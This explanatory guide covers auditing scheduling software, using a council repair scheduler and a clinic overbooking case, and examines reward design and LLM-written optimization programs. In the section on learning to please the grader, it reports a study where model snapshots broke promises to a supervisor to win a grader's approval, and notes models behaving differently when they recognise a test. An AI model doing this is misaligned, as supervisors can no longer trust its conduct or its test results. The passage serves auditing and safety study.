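The auditor needs pairs of cases to test a tool that ranks people by points. The auditor enters two tenants who are identical except that one is 80 and the other 40, then lengthens the younger tenant's wait until the order changes. The extra wait at that point shows how much waiting the tool treats as equal to the 40-year age difference. The auditor should repeat the test with different faults, because the software might give age more weight when a boiler has failed. Testing every combination of facts soon becomes impractical, since eight yes-or-no facts already produce 256 combinations. Staff can suggest which ones matter, and the auditor can add some at random.

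Invented cases need some care:

- The auditor should use a test copy, because invented jobs in the live system could send vans to empty addresses while real tenants wait.
- Software may round its inputs. If the scheduler rounds travel times to the nearest quarter of an hour, a test at 1.06 hours is really a test at one hour.
- Two cases may tie, so the auditor should enter them in both orders.
- Every result should have the software version beside it, since an update could change the answer.

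(Researchers also try to infer the reward function of a learned scheduler from its behavior, a related problem with even more possible answers.)

### Mistaking a constraint for a preference

All of these calculations assume that the auditor knows the scheduler's constraints. Suppose only a few of the council's vans can make the trip to District B, so technicians can spend at most 20 hours a day there, and the auditor doesn't know this. The scheduler would plan only 10 jobs in B even if each one counted as ten jobs in A. An auditor who reported that *w* was at most 2 would have mistaken a shortage of vans for a low weight on jobs in B.

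An auditor can reveal the limit by running the scheduler on an invented day. If District A has only 40 jobs that day, 60 hours are left over, enough for 30 jobs in District B. If the scheduler still plans only 10 jobs in B, something other than the weights is holding the number down.

A hidden minimum misleads in the other direction. Suppose the software contains a firm rule of at least 20 jobs a day in B. When a job there takes two hours, the plan is 60 jobs in A and 20 in B, and the exact method gives a weight of 2. When it takes 1.5 hours, the plan is 70 jobs in A and 20 in B, and the weight comes out as 1.5, although the council's view of its tenants has not changed. When the number of jobs in B stays at 20 and the inferred weight changes with the travel time, the auditor should suspect a rule.

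Researchers can also infer the constraints if they know the objective. Chan and colleagues describe a study that used published prices and power schedules to infer limits that traders in MISO's electricity market could not see. Researchers can infer the objective and the constraints together in some special cases, but for an audit it is usually simpler to ask the dispatchers what constraints apply to the vans.

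### Weights that nobody chose

Even with the right constraints, very different formulas can lead to the same decisions. In one study of prostate cancer that Chan and colleagues review, simple linear models with a few goals reproduced radiation treatments that planners had designed with complex models and many goals. This is convenient for planning new treatments, but it also means that a formula that matches past decisions may not be the one that produced them.

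Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that when software is trained to decide who receives something and who does not, whatever allocation results, some set of welfare weights would make it the best one. The same is true of drawing names from a hat, since the auditor can always assign high weights to the winners and low weights to the losers. Finding weights that fit is therefore no evidence that anybody intended them. Björkegren and colleagues' method is more demanding, because it lets the weights depend on only a few characteristics, but it still does not identify a motive.

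PROGRESA's administrators first classified households as poor or not poor by income, then built a score that approximated this classification from facts such as household structure, language and housing materials. Community review of the resulting list changed the status of a few households. This procedure never required anyone to decide how much an indigenous household's welfare should count. The designers might have believed that all households would gain equally, in which case they would have read the ranking quite differently. Officials can use an implied weight to see the consequences of their rule and then say whether they accept them.

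The choice of characteristics also affects the inferred weights. Björkegren and colleagues give the example that if an analyst studies a racially biased policy without including race, the bias may appear as a preference for certain incomes, because income is correlated with race. An auditor should therefore include characteristics that people suspect of influencing decisions, as well as those that ought to influence them.

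### When the benefits are wrong or missing

The PROGRESA method assumes that any outcome missing from the model either did not change or did not matter to the policy. When the researchers left out consumption, the implied weights were close to the original ranking, and the apparent favoritism toward indigenous households returned. They did not include families' long-term investments, which the policy might also have valued. Recipients also shared money with their neighbors. If some kinds of household shared more than others, the estimated benefits would be inaccurate, and the experiment could not measure such differences.

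Similar errors can arise when some cases take more resources than others. Nearly all the PROGRESA households in the sample would have received about the same payment, so the researchers could treat the cost of helping each one as equal. But a repair in B takes twice as long as one in A. An auditor who applied the ranking method to the council's log without adjusting for hours would see every job in A ahead of every job in B and conclude that B's tenants counted for less, even though equal weights produce the same order.

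An organization without a randomized trial can use weaker evidence on benefits, such as inspections before and after repairs, and test how much the inferred weights depend on that evidence. Suppose the inspector is unsure whether a repair in B prevents the same harm as one in A or twice as much. A value of *w* near 1 then implies a weight between 0.5 and 1 on the welfare of B's tenants. More tests of the software would not narrow that range, so the council should spend its money on inspections.

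The register of objectives should include inferred weights, marked as inferred. For the scheduler, the entry could read: "One job in B counts as 0.975 to 1.06 jobs in A; inferred from three invented days on the current release; assumes no separate limit on hours in B." If the supplier disputes the figure, it can disclose the formula.

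## Re-solving the problem to see what the objective costs and whom

An auditor who knows what the council's scheduler maximizes still can't say what would be lost under a different plan. To find out, the auditor changes one thing in the problem, solves it again and compares the two plans. The auditor needs the day's jobs, the repair times and the limits, but may not need the supplier's help, because the repair problem fits in a spreadsheet. Before changing anything, the auditor should check that solving the unchanged problem reproduces the real schedule of 80 jobs in District A and 10 in District B.

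### Reading the shadow prices

For a linear program, some of the answers are available without a second run. Along with the best plan, the solver can report a shadow price for each constraint, which is the change in the best score when that limit rises by one unit. AIMMS (2018), a maker of optimization software, uses the example of a potato chip factory that maximizes profit. Another minute of packing time adds $0.33 to profit, another minute of frying adds $0.17, and another minute of slicing adds nothing because the factory already has 30 slicing minutes to spare.

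These are the shadow prices for the repair scheduler, with a last column that the auditor has to work out by comparing the plans:

| Limit | Now | Completed jobs gained from one more | Who gains and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician hours | 100 | 0.5 | B gains half a job |
| Jobs waiting in A | 80 | 0.5 | A gains one job, B loses half a job |
| Jobs waiting in B | 40 | 0 | No change in either district |

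The last row means that if a 41st tenant in B reports a fault, the score stays the same, although one more household is waiting. A manager judged on completed jobs would have a reason to encourage tenants in A to report faults and no reason to encourage tenants in B.

A guarantee has a shadow price too. With at least 20 jobs a day guaranteed in B, the best plan is 60 jobs in A and 20 in B, or 80 in total. Raising the guarantee to 21 changes the best plan to 58 in A and 21 in B, or 79 in total. Each additional guaranteed job in B therefore lowers the total by one, because A loses two jobs and B gains one. The guarantee also changes the shadow price of a technician hour. An extra hour now completes a whole job instead of half, and that job is in A. The auditor should recheck all the shadow prices after adding any rule.

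### When shadow prices mislead

AIMMS warns that conclusions from shadow prices generally hold only for small changes, made one at a time. The table compares the totals a manager would predict from half a job per hour with the totals from re-solving the problem.

| Technician hours | Predicted total | Actual best total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 160 | 120 | 120 |
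| 200 | 140 | 120 |

Below 80 hours, each hour lost means one fewer job done in A, and above 160 hours there are no jobs left to do. A prediction can also be wrong when two things change at once. Taken separately, adding 60 hours raises the total by 30 jobs, and having 20 fewer jobs to do in A lowers it by 10. Together they raise it by 10, not 20, because technicians run out of work.

At exactly 80 hours, the shadow price is ambiguous. One more hour adds half a job in B, but one fewer loses a whole job in A, so any figure from 0.5 to 1 is valid and the solver may report any of them. This is called degeneracy, and it occurs when more limits meet at the best plan than are needed to determine it. According to *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (Koltai and Tatay, 2011), most linear programming software gives managers misleading information in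 such cases.

A correct shadow price can be of little use near the edge of the range over which it holds. *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS* (Dimény and Koltai, 2020) compares three small problems in which a limit of 14.5 has the same shadow price, 1.04, and the price holds up to a limit of 15. Beyond 15, the price falls to 1.00 in one problem and to 0.43 in another, while the third has no possible plan. Dimény and Koltai recommend solving the problem over the whole range that a manager might consider, which now takes little computing.

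Whole-number problems need the same treatment. If technicians can't leave a job half finished, the 101st hour adds nothing and the 102nd adds a complete job. Many schedules also contain yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot in District B. The auditor can learn little about those from the value of an extra hour, and should instead solve the problem once with the depot and once without it.

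### Changing the weights, the guarantees and the objective

Varying the weights to explore other plans finds only two here. The plan has 80 jobs in A and 10 in B until the weight of a job in B passes 2, when it switches directly to 20 in A and 40 in B. An auditor who tried a dozen weights could easily tell the councillors, wrongly, that their only choices were 90 jobs or 60 in total.

To find the remaining trade-offs, the auditor keeps the original objective, requires at least 10 jobs in B, then 15, then 20, and records the best total each time. This also works for whole-number problems, where some reasonable compromises aren't optimal under any weights.

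The auditor can also replace the objective, for example by having the scheduler maximize the share of jobs done in whichever district is worse served. The scheduler will then move hours to B until the shares are equal, so *a*/80 = *b*/40, which means *a* = 2*b*. Since *a* + 2*b* = 100, technicians do 50 jobs in A and 25 in B.

| Plan | Jobs in A | Jobs in B | Total | Share of A's jobs | Share of B's jobs |
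|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most completed jobs | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 25% |
| At least 20 jobs in B | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% | 50% |
| Equal shares | 50 | 25 | 75 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

These three plans lie on a trade-off frontier, the set of decisions where improving any goal means worsening another. A plan with 60 jobs in A and 15 in B is not on the frontier, because technicians could use its 10 idle hours to do five more jobs in B without doing fewer in A.

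Rosenfeld and Xu separate how to reach the frontier, which economists call the Pareto front, from which point on it is preferable. The auditor can answer the first question by calculation, but the second is for the people with authority over the service to decide, and the table shows them what would be lost with each choice.

The auditor's definition of the second goal determines where the frontier ends. If that goal is the share in the worse-served district, the frontier stops at equal shares, because any further move makes A the worse-served district. If that goal is the number of jobs in B, the frontier continues to 20 jobs in A and 40 in B, for a total of 60. The auditor should state the goals above the table, because a different definition can remove options from the table.

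### Plans that score almost as well

Suppose the council would accept 10% fewer completed jobs, or 81 instead of 90. Technicians could then do 62 jobs in A and 19 in B. The share of jobs completed would rise from 25% to 47.5% in B and fall from 100% to 77.5% in A.

Operations researchers have a technique for finding such plans, called modeling to generate alternatives. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, trace the idea to work on infrastructure planning and agricultural economics in the 1970s. It is now common in energy planning. The usual steps are:

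1. Solve the original problem and note the best score.
2. Add a constraint that the score may not fall below it by more than a chosen percentage.
3. Replace the objective with a new one, such as the most jobs in B, and solve again.
4. Repeat with other objectives.

*ORACLE* (2025) notes that most versions of the technique differ only in how they choose the weights for the new objectives. For the repair problem with a 10% tolerance, maximizing the number of jobs in B gives 62 in A and 19 in B. Minimizing it gives 80 in A and 1 in B, with 18 hours unused. Those two plans and the original one are the corners of a triangle that contains every plan within the tolerance.

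Researchers also look for facts that hold for every plan within the tolerance, as in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021). In this example, A gets at least 62 jobs in every such plan. None of these plans gives the two districts equal shares, because that would reduce the total by about 17%. A councillor who wants equal shares therefore has to argue for accepting a larger loss than the tolerance allows.

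Viens and colleagues construct a problem in which giving up 1% of the main goal improves a second goal a hundredfold. They chose the numbers to show how much a small tolerance can matter. The effect is smaller in the repair example, where each percentage point of tolerance allows at most 0.9 more jobs in B.

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) points out that good plans may differ by less than the uncertainty in the problem. When they do, there is little reason to prefer the "best" plan. But the auditor should test whether this is the case, because an error that affects both plans equally doesn't make them equally good. If jobs in B took 1.8 hours instead of 2, spending 38 hours there instead of 20 would reduce the number of completed jobs by 8 rather than 9. The council shouldn't dismiss that loss as forecasting error.

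Once the council accepts a total of 81, the number of completed jobs no longer determines whether B gets 1 job or 19. That depends on something else, such as the solver's internal procedure, a supplier's shortlist or a decision by the council. Tenants get a different service under each plan, so choosing among the plans is a policy decision even if a technician makes it, and so is setting the tolerance.

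Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can return a "solution pool" of alternatives, but someone has to decide which of them the councillors see. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of energy imports that also uses a 10% tolerance, warns that methods that produce only a few alternatives may miss important ones. The auditor should at least ask for the plans that give each district the most and the least.

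### Overbooked medical appointments

Some clinics book two patients into one slot because they expect some patients not to come. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines software that selects which patients to double-book. A predictive model estimates each patient's chance of turning up. An optimizer then searches for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

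Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, illustrate this with five patients and four half-hour slots. The efficient schedule double-books the two patients least likely to come and puts the third least likely in the next slot. If both double-booked patients arrive, one waits half an hour and the patient in the next slot is delayed too. One of the patients most likely to come never has to wait.

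According to Jercich's *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*, the data covered about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the US East Coast. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) reports that about 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% were Black. Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, which the researchers link to obstacles such as transport and getting time off work. With the standard scheduling method, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

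The delay caused by overbooking falls on patients who come even though the model predicted that they might not. Patients who stay at home don't wait, so the delay misses the unreliable patients for whom it might seem fair.

The researchers compared four remedies. Their "race-aware" objective leaves the predictions unchanged but minimizes the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than that of all patients. Their "race-unaware" objective minimizes the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest. The other two remedies change the predictions.

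| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 30% | None |
| Race-aware objective | Not statistically significant | 1% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Predictions without social and economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Same predicted risk for everyone | None | 14% |

Changing the objective worked better than removing details such as zip code and employment. Removing those details did not close the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments is also correlated with race. With a different objective, the clinic could keep its accurate predictions but stop using them to concentrate waiting in one group.

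Equal treatment reduces the repair service's completed jobs by 17% but lowers the clinic's schedule quality by only 1%. This is probably because the clinic had many schedules of almost equal quality, while each extra job in District B means two fewer in A. Managers could hardly have guessed either figure without solving the problem again. The 1% is a change in a weighted sum, so it could consist of overtime for doctors or longer waits for other patients. A clinic that repeats the test should report each part of the sum separately.

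Shanklin and colleagues thought in 2022 that US rules were unlikely to prohibit using race to schedule appointments, but they noted that the law varies by use and jurisdiction, so a clinic would need current legal advice. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) instead gives each customer a maximum wait in advance. That would protect patients in the worst slots without recording their race, but it might not equalize average waits between groups.

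In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, a Virginia Commonwealth University interview, co-author Shannon Harris suggests that clinics also check for gaps by sex and other characteristics and adjust the objective in the same way. Harris expects some patients to question the need for a change and others to be offended that the bias occurred.

The closest field evidence concerns a different remedy. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) describes how, in 2022, the MetroHealth system in Cleveland used predictions of missed appointments to decide whom to phone. Staff called a random selection of patients with at least a 15% risk of missing an appointment and offered help such as transport or a remote appointment. Among Black patients, the no-show rate was 36% lower for those who received a call than for those who did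 not.

That trial did not test the race-aware objective, but it suggests an option that the scheduling formula leaves out, which is to get more patients to come so that the clinic has less reason to overbook anyone. The repair service has a similar option, since letting technicians stay in District B between jobs would give B more repairs without reducing A's. Such an improvement moves the whole frontier, so the auditor should look for one before asking councillors to choose which tenants will lose out.

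### Goals that nobody measured

A frontier shows only the goals that someone thought to measure. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* raises this objection to methods that trade several objectives against each other, because they generally assume that the analyst knows the relevant objectives and can model them. The repair table has columns for jobs and districts but none for the seriousness of the faults, so a councillor could not learn from it that some plans leave more boilers broken than others.

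The usual response is to search among plans that score slightly worse on the measured goal. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) explains that some of these plans may do better on unmodeled goals, such as public acceptance. Suppose again that 30 of the jobs in each district are serious faults. If technicians do those first, the original plan fixes 40 of the 60. The search found the plan with 62 jobs in A and 19 in B, which fixes 49, even though the formula does not refer to serious faults.

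Even the plan with only one job in B might be useful, because it leaves 18 technician hours free, which a dispatcher who has just dealt with a burst water main might value. The auditor should therefore show a varied set of plans to dispatchers, technicians and tenants and ask what is wrong with each. If someone raises a goal that is missing from the table, the auditor adds a column for it and solves the problem again.

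This answers only part of the objection, because the search considers only plans that score close to the maximum on the original objective. The plan that fixes all 60 serious faults completes 70 jobs, 22% below the maximum, so a search with a 10% tolerance would have missed it. When the objective is in doubt, the auditor should widen the tolerance or start again from a different objective.

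## Schedulers that are learned or written by AI

A person wrote the formula in the council's scheduler, so an auditor who obtains it can work out what it favors. Newer tools can make this harder. A supplier might train a scheduler on rewards instead of writing its rules. A manager might describe the problem to a language model and have it write the optimization program. Or the council might ask an AI agent to book the day's repairs without giving it a formula. The table shows which of the earlier audit steps still work.

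| Audit step | Trained on a reward | Written by a language model | Agent with no formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the objective | Yes, in the reward function | Yes, in the generated code | No |
| Check it against the service's purpose | Yes | Yes | Only through its results |
| Infer weights from invented cases | Yes | Yes, but reading the code is quicker | Yes, but answers can vary between runs |
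| Change one thing and solve again | Only by retraining | Yes | No, but a separate solver can show the alternatives |

### Schedulers trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, such as sending a technician to a job, and receives a number, called a reward, from a formula called the reward function. Over many simulated days, it adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. The finished scheduler may be a neural network with millions of internal numbers, none of which is the value of a repair in District B.

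The auditor can still read and test the reward function before looking at the scheduler. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 research papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail.

One way to check a reward function is to compare its scores for two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions they examined, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

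Another check finds the risk at which the reward treats a gamble and a safe choice as equal. For the cars, the safe choice was to stay parked and the gamble was to drive with some chance of crashing. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (These were research projects, one of them based on a racing video game.)

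The same calculation works for repairs. Suppose a scheduler earns 1 point for each completed job and loses 10 for each home whose heating fails. Servicing an old boiler takes four hours and counts as one job. In that time a technician could finish four one-hour jobs instead. If the boiler has a chance *q* of failing without the service, the two choices score the same when:

1 = 4 − 10*q*, so *q* = 0.3.

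The reward therefore favors skipping the service unless the boiler has more than a 30% chance of failing. A manager who has never thought about a 10-point penalty can still say whether she would take a 30% risk of leaving a family without heat. If she would accept no more than a 2% risk, the penalty has to be 150 points.

Developers have a reason to keep such penalties low. Early in training, when the software still makes many mistakes, a heavy penalty can teach a car never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with a better driver, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the software improves. The level of risk people will accept should not depend on how well the software currently performs.

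The other six checks translate into questions for the supplier:

| Check | Question about a repair scheduler |
|---|---|
| Hints mixed with goals | Does the reward pay for short drives, which matter only if they lead to more repairs? |
| Loopholes | Can the scheduler earn two points by splitting one job into two visits? |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something important, such as days without hot water? |
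| Double counting | Do the penalties for lateness and for complaints both charge for the same delay? |
| Trial-and-error tuning | Did developers adjust the weights until the schedules looked right? |
| Incomplete description | How far ahead does the reward count, and when does a simulated day end? |

Adding hints to a reward is known as reward shaping, and 13 of the 19 papers did it. One paper penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A bonus for short drives might speed up a repair scheduler's training, but it would count against every tenant in District B. Knox and colleagues advise developers to write the real goal separately and to use only hints that provably leave the best behavior unchanged.

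All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error. A weight chosen this way reflects what made one training method behave well in one simulator. The supplier therefore can't defend the 10-point penalty as a judgment about cold homes, and the register of objectives should list it as "tuned by developers".

### Learning to please the grader

A sound reward function does not guarantee that the trained software pursues what its designers wanted. Some language models can reason about the grader, the process that scores them, and aim for its approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the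 task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

Each copy then had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. With a late training snapshot, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

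The risk that a scheduler follows its grader rather than its developers applies mainly to agents built on language models, because a small network that sees only job lists and travel times is unlikely to have any notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the highest-scoring action is also the one the developers want. An auditor therefore needs test cases in which a high score and good service conflict, such as a repair that a technician could mark as complete without fixing the fault.

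### Reward reports

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard document for systems of this kind. They argue that choosing what to optimize, and how, amounts to a political decision. A reward report has six sections: basic details, the intent of the optimization, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance.

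Much of this overlaps with the register of objectives, but three items are new. "Oversight metrics" are figures that the organization monitors but does not include in the reward, such as differences between groups. "Update triggers" are events that require a review of the report, possibly including a demand from an affected group. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

These items matter because a system can change the conditions in which it works. Suppose tenants in District B notice that technicians rarely come, so they report 30 jobs a day instead of 40. Technicians still do 10 jobs a day there, so the share completed rises from 25% to 33% even though they do no more repairs. If the supplier then retrains the scheduler on those records, it will underestimate how much work B needs. A trigger set at, for example, 35 reports a day would prompt someone to investigate the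 drop.

In the policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers write reward reports before a system goes into use and keep revising them afterwards. Their worked examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, so the format has not yet been shown to work for a public service with a waiting list. Because developers fill in the reports themselves, an auditor should check their answers against the scheduler's decisions.

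### Optimization programs written by a language model

Suppose the head of housing repairs types, "Complete as many repairs as possible, with at least 20 a day in District B." A language model can turn this into an objective, constraints and a program for a solver. Auditors can apply all the earlier audit steps to the result because they can read the code. The danger is that nobody reads it, because the solver runs and reports that the plan is "optimal".

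When a solver reports an "optimal" result, it means only that the solver found the best answer to the problem as coded. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 561 optimization tasks to 11 language models. The best model got 91.3% right and the worst got 37.1%. Solvers reported an optimal result for 4,602 of the models' programs, but the best score was wrong for 338 of those, about 7%.

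Most errors seem to be in the constraints and not in the objective. *ORSMT* (2026) breaks down 1,905 outputs that failed its logical checks:

| Fault (one output can have several) | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Excludes valid decisions | 1,232 |
| Allows extra decisions | 1,114 |
| Ranks decisions by a different objective | 203 |

Organizations express their guarantees as constraints, so omitting a constraint can remove a guarantee to tenants. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such errors, has a category for unstated rules about policy and eligibility. The council's staff may all know that they never leave a home with a newborn baby unheated overnight, but if nobody includes that rule in the request, the program may omit it.

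*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) warns that an objective can look correct while slightly wrong coefficients change its priorities. In the repair problem, an error that raised the weight of a job in B above 2 would change them.

The usual way to fix a faulty program written by a language model is to send the solver's error messages back to the model. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, this addresses only pure coding errors, which are 21% to 31% of failures. The other faulty programs run without an error message. On one set of problems that combined several requirements, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced programs with a workable solution 91.1% of the time, but with a correct formulation only 0.5% of the time.

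The survey also describes a better test, ReLoop, which changes the number in a constraint and checks whether the best total changes. If the manager raises the minimum in B from 20 jobs to 25, the best total should fall from 80 to 75. A total that stays at 90 means the minimum is missing from the code.

But the score can change with the target even when the rule is wrong. Suppose the language model wrote the minimum as a penalty of half a point for each missing job. Raising the target from 20 to 25 would lower the score from 85 to 82.5, so the program would pass, although B gets 10 jobs either way. *ORSMT* found that ReLoop judged 202 outputs with a wrong objective and passed 200 of them. The auditor should check the schedule as well as the score, and should choose a day when the minimum affects the schedule. On a day with 160 technician hours it would have no effect, because every job gets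 done anyway.

Asking a second language model to check the first is a weak safeguard, because different models can fail on the same problems. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) found four problems that went wrong with all three models it tested, at least 100 times each, and attributes the failures to features of the problem statements, such as long lists of constraints. A person who knows the service is a better check if they can read the material. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) has the language model list what each number in the request means before it builds anything. A housing manager could check a line such as "20: minimum jobs a day in District B, firm rule" without knowing any code.

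Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. *FrontierOR* (2026) finds that wrongly specified constraints are no longer the most common error for two of the stronger models it tested. But more accurate models will still have to interpret vague requests. Li and colleagues could score their tasks because each had a verified answer. If the manager had typed "as many repairs as possible, shared fairly", then 80 jobs with a minimum for B and 75 jobs in equal shares would both be reasonable readings, and a language model that picked one would be making a decision for the council.

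### TRACE and readable rules

Language models can also write the rule that makes each assignment, so no solver has to run each day. *TRACE* (Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez, 2026) describes a system that does this for computing tasks. A language model proposes short programs that assign each incoming task to a processor. The system tests each program, measures its average cost and uses the best ones as starting points for new programs, up to a total of 3,000. Meanwhile, other AI agents study the logs to learn how the processors behave, for example by building a formula that predicts how long a task will take.

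People still write the objective, which counts the delay or energy use of each completed task and a large penalty for each dropped one. Judging from the published figures, in a test on mobile network data the penalty for dropping one block of data equaled the energy TRACE used to process about 25 blocks. TRACE's best rule dropped no blocks and used 65% less energy than the industry's standard method.

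Ayala-Romero and colleagues also asked three AI models to score the best rule from each of five methods, from 1 to 5:

| Method | Uses real quantities | Auditability | Prediction by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 3.33 | 4.67 | 1.00 |
| ReEvo | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| EoH | 1.00 | 1.33 | 4.47 |
| HSEvo | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.27 |
| FunSearch | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.00 |

The two right-hand columns differ. An engineer can find and adjust the part of TRACE's rule that keeps processors from overloading, but nobody can work out an assignment by hand because the rule uses the prediction formula. ReEvo's rule is three lines of remainder arithmetic that anyone can follow, but it has no connection to how the processors perform.

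These scores are weak evidence because the judges saw only one rule from each method, and Ayala-Romero and colleagues call the scores indicative. "Auditability" here meant how quickly an operator could find and edit the logic for busy processors, and did not cover whose tasks wait. An average cost doesn't show how delays are divided among users either, so a rule could score 5 for auditability and still put every delay on the same users.

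### Agents with no stated formula

SR 26-2 does not cover AI agents, which are usually language models that can take actions such as booking visits. An agent told to "follow the repairs policy" may have no objective in its instructions, and the policy may not state one either.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found an underspecified question in a public test of how well language models apply written rules. The question asks for the total cost of a flight, including baggage fees. A first-class passenger checks four bags, and two of them can have complimentary status, which raises a bag's weight allowance from 50 to 70 pounds. The rules do not specify which two. If items 2 and 3 on the passenger's list get the benefit, the trip costs $1,019. If items 2 and 5 get it, the trip costs $949, because item 5 weighs 69 pounds and its surcharge falls from $100 to $30.

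The test's program applies the benefit to the bags where it saves the most, and grades other answers against the resulting total. The task did not include that objective, so Xiao and Cai conclude that a different total does not show that a model misapplied the fees.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had already noticed the gap. When they translated the airline's rules into formal logic, 94 of the 300 cases had two or three permitted answers, and they had to add an instruction to choose the cheapest, which favors the passenger. An airline's agent could follow every written rule and choose the most expensive answer instead, and the passenger would pay $70 more without anyone having decided that they should.

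In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how language models make such choices repeatedly. Each of 20 models divided tasks among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The allocator could see running figures for efficiency (successful tasks relative to their cost) and inequality, and the researchers measured how it balanced the two by default. They also ran some simple rules for comparison. Fairness in the table runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that every recipient got the same number of tasks.

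| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: choose from the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 |

Shi and colleagues describe most of the models as strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality. But no model reached 60% of the efficient rule's efficiency, and Grok-4 did worse than the fair rule on both measures. This comparison with simple rules suggests that much of the inequality added little output.

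The balance between fairness and efficiency also shifted with small changes to the instructions. Limiting DeepSeek's explanations to one sentence lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for high inequality raised its fairness by 0.23 and reduced its efficiency by about a quarter. The models date from 2025 and the tasks were quiz questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current agent would treat tenants. They do show that an instruction meant to save money on computing can change how a model distributes resources.

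### A procedure for AI schedulers

The owner of the service should write down the objective before anyone uses the tool, including how to break ties and what to do when two rules conflict. For the council, this could be "at least 20 jobs a day in District B, then as many jobs as possible". This sentence goes in the register of objectives with the name of whoever approved it. If people cannot agree on a sentence, an agent should not make the choice.

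The auditor then gives the tool and a plain solver with that objective the same days to schedule. Suppose an agent books 64 jobs in A and 14 in B, while the solver books 60 and 20. The agent is six jobs short of the minimum in B. It has also wasted time, since 14 jobs in B leave enough hours for 72 in A. The auditor should report the two problems separately, because more hours might not fix the shortfall and a stricter minimum would not fix the waste. Either may have a good reason, such as a tenant asking for a later visit, and the agent's records should show it.

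A solver can sometimes do the whole allocation. Nair and colleagues used language models only to extract the facts of each case and had a solver apply the rules. Three of the four models they tested then got at least 94% of the airline cases right, compared with at most 38% when the models answered directly. But the method got only 31% right on income tax, and it brought no consistent gain on workplace conduct, where the rules call for judgment.

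A transparent baseline can be wrong too. Xiao and Cai found that a reference program for tax questions omitted an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero, which affected 27 of its 300 answers. Rerunning the program would have repeated the error, so auditors should check a baseline against a few small cases solved by hand before trusting it.

An auditor should repeat each invented case more often with an agent than with ordinary software, because an agent may answer the same question differently each time. The auditor should also vary the wording. Nair and colleagues rewrote each query in six ways, including a cheerful version and a frustrated one, and one model's accuracy on the airline cases fell from 38% to 27% when it answered directly. For the council, the auditor could report the same boiler fault in a polite message and an angry one, 100 times each, and compare how often each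 gets a same-day visit. The messages should look real, since Højmark and colleagues saw models change their answers when they recognized a test.

Finally, the council should log every change to the agent's instructions or its underlying model as a change of policy, and rerun a standard set of cases each time. Part of the log might look like this, with each change tested separately on the same 100-hour day:

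| Change | Reason given | Jobs in B before | Jobs in B after |
|---|---|---|---|
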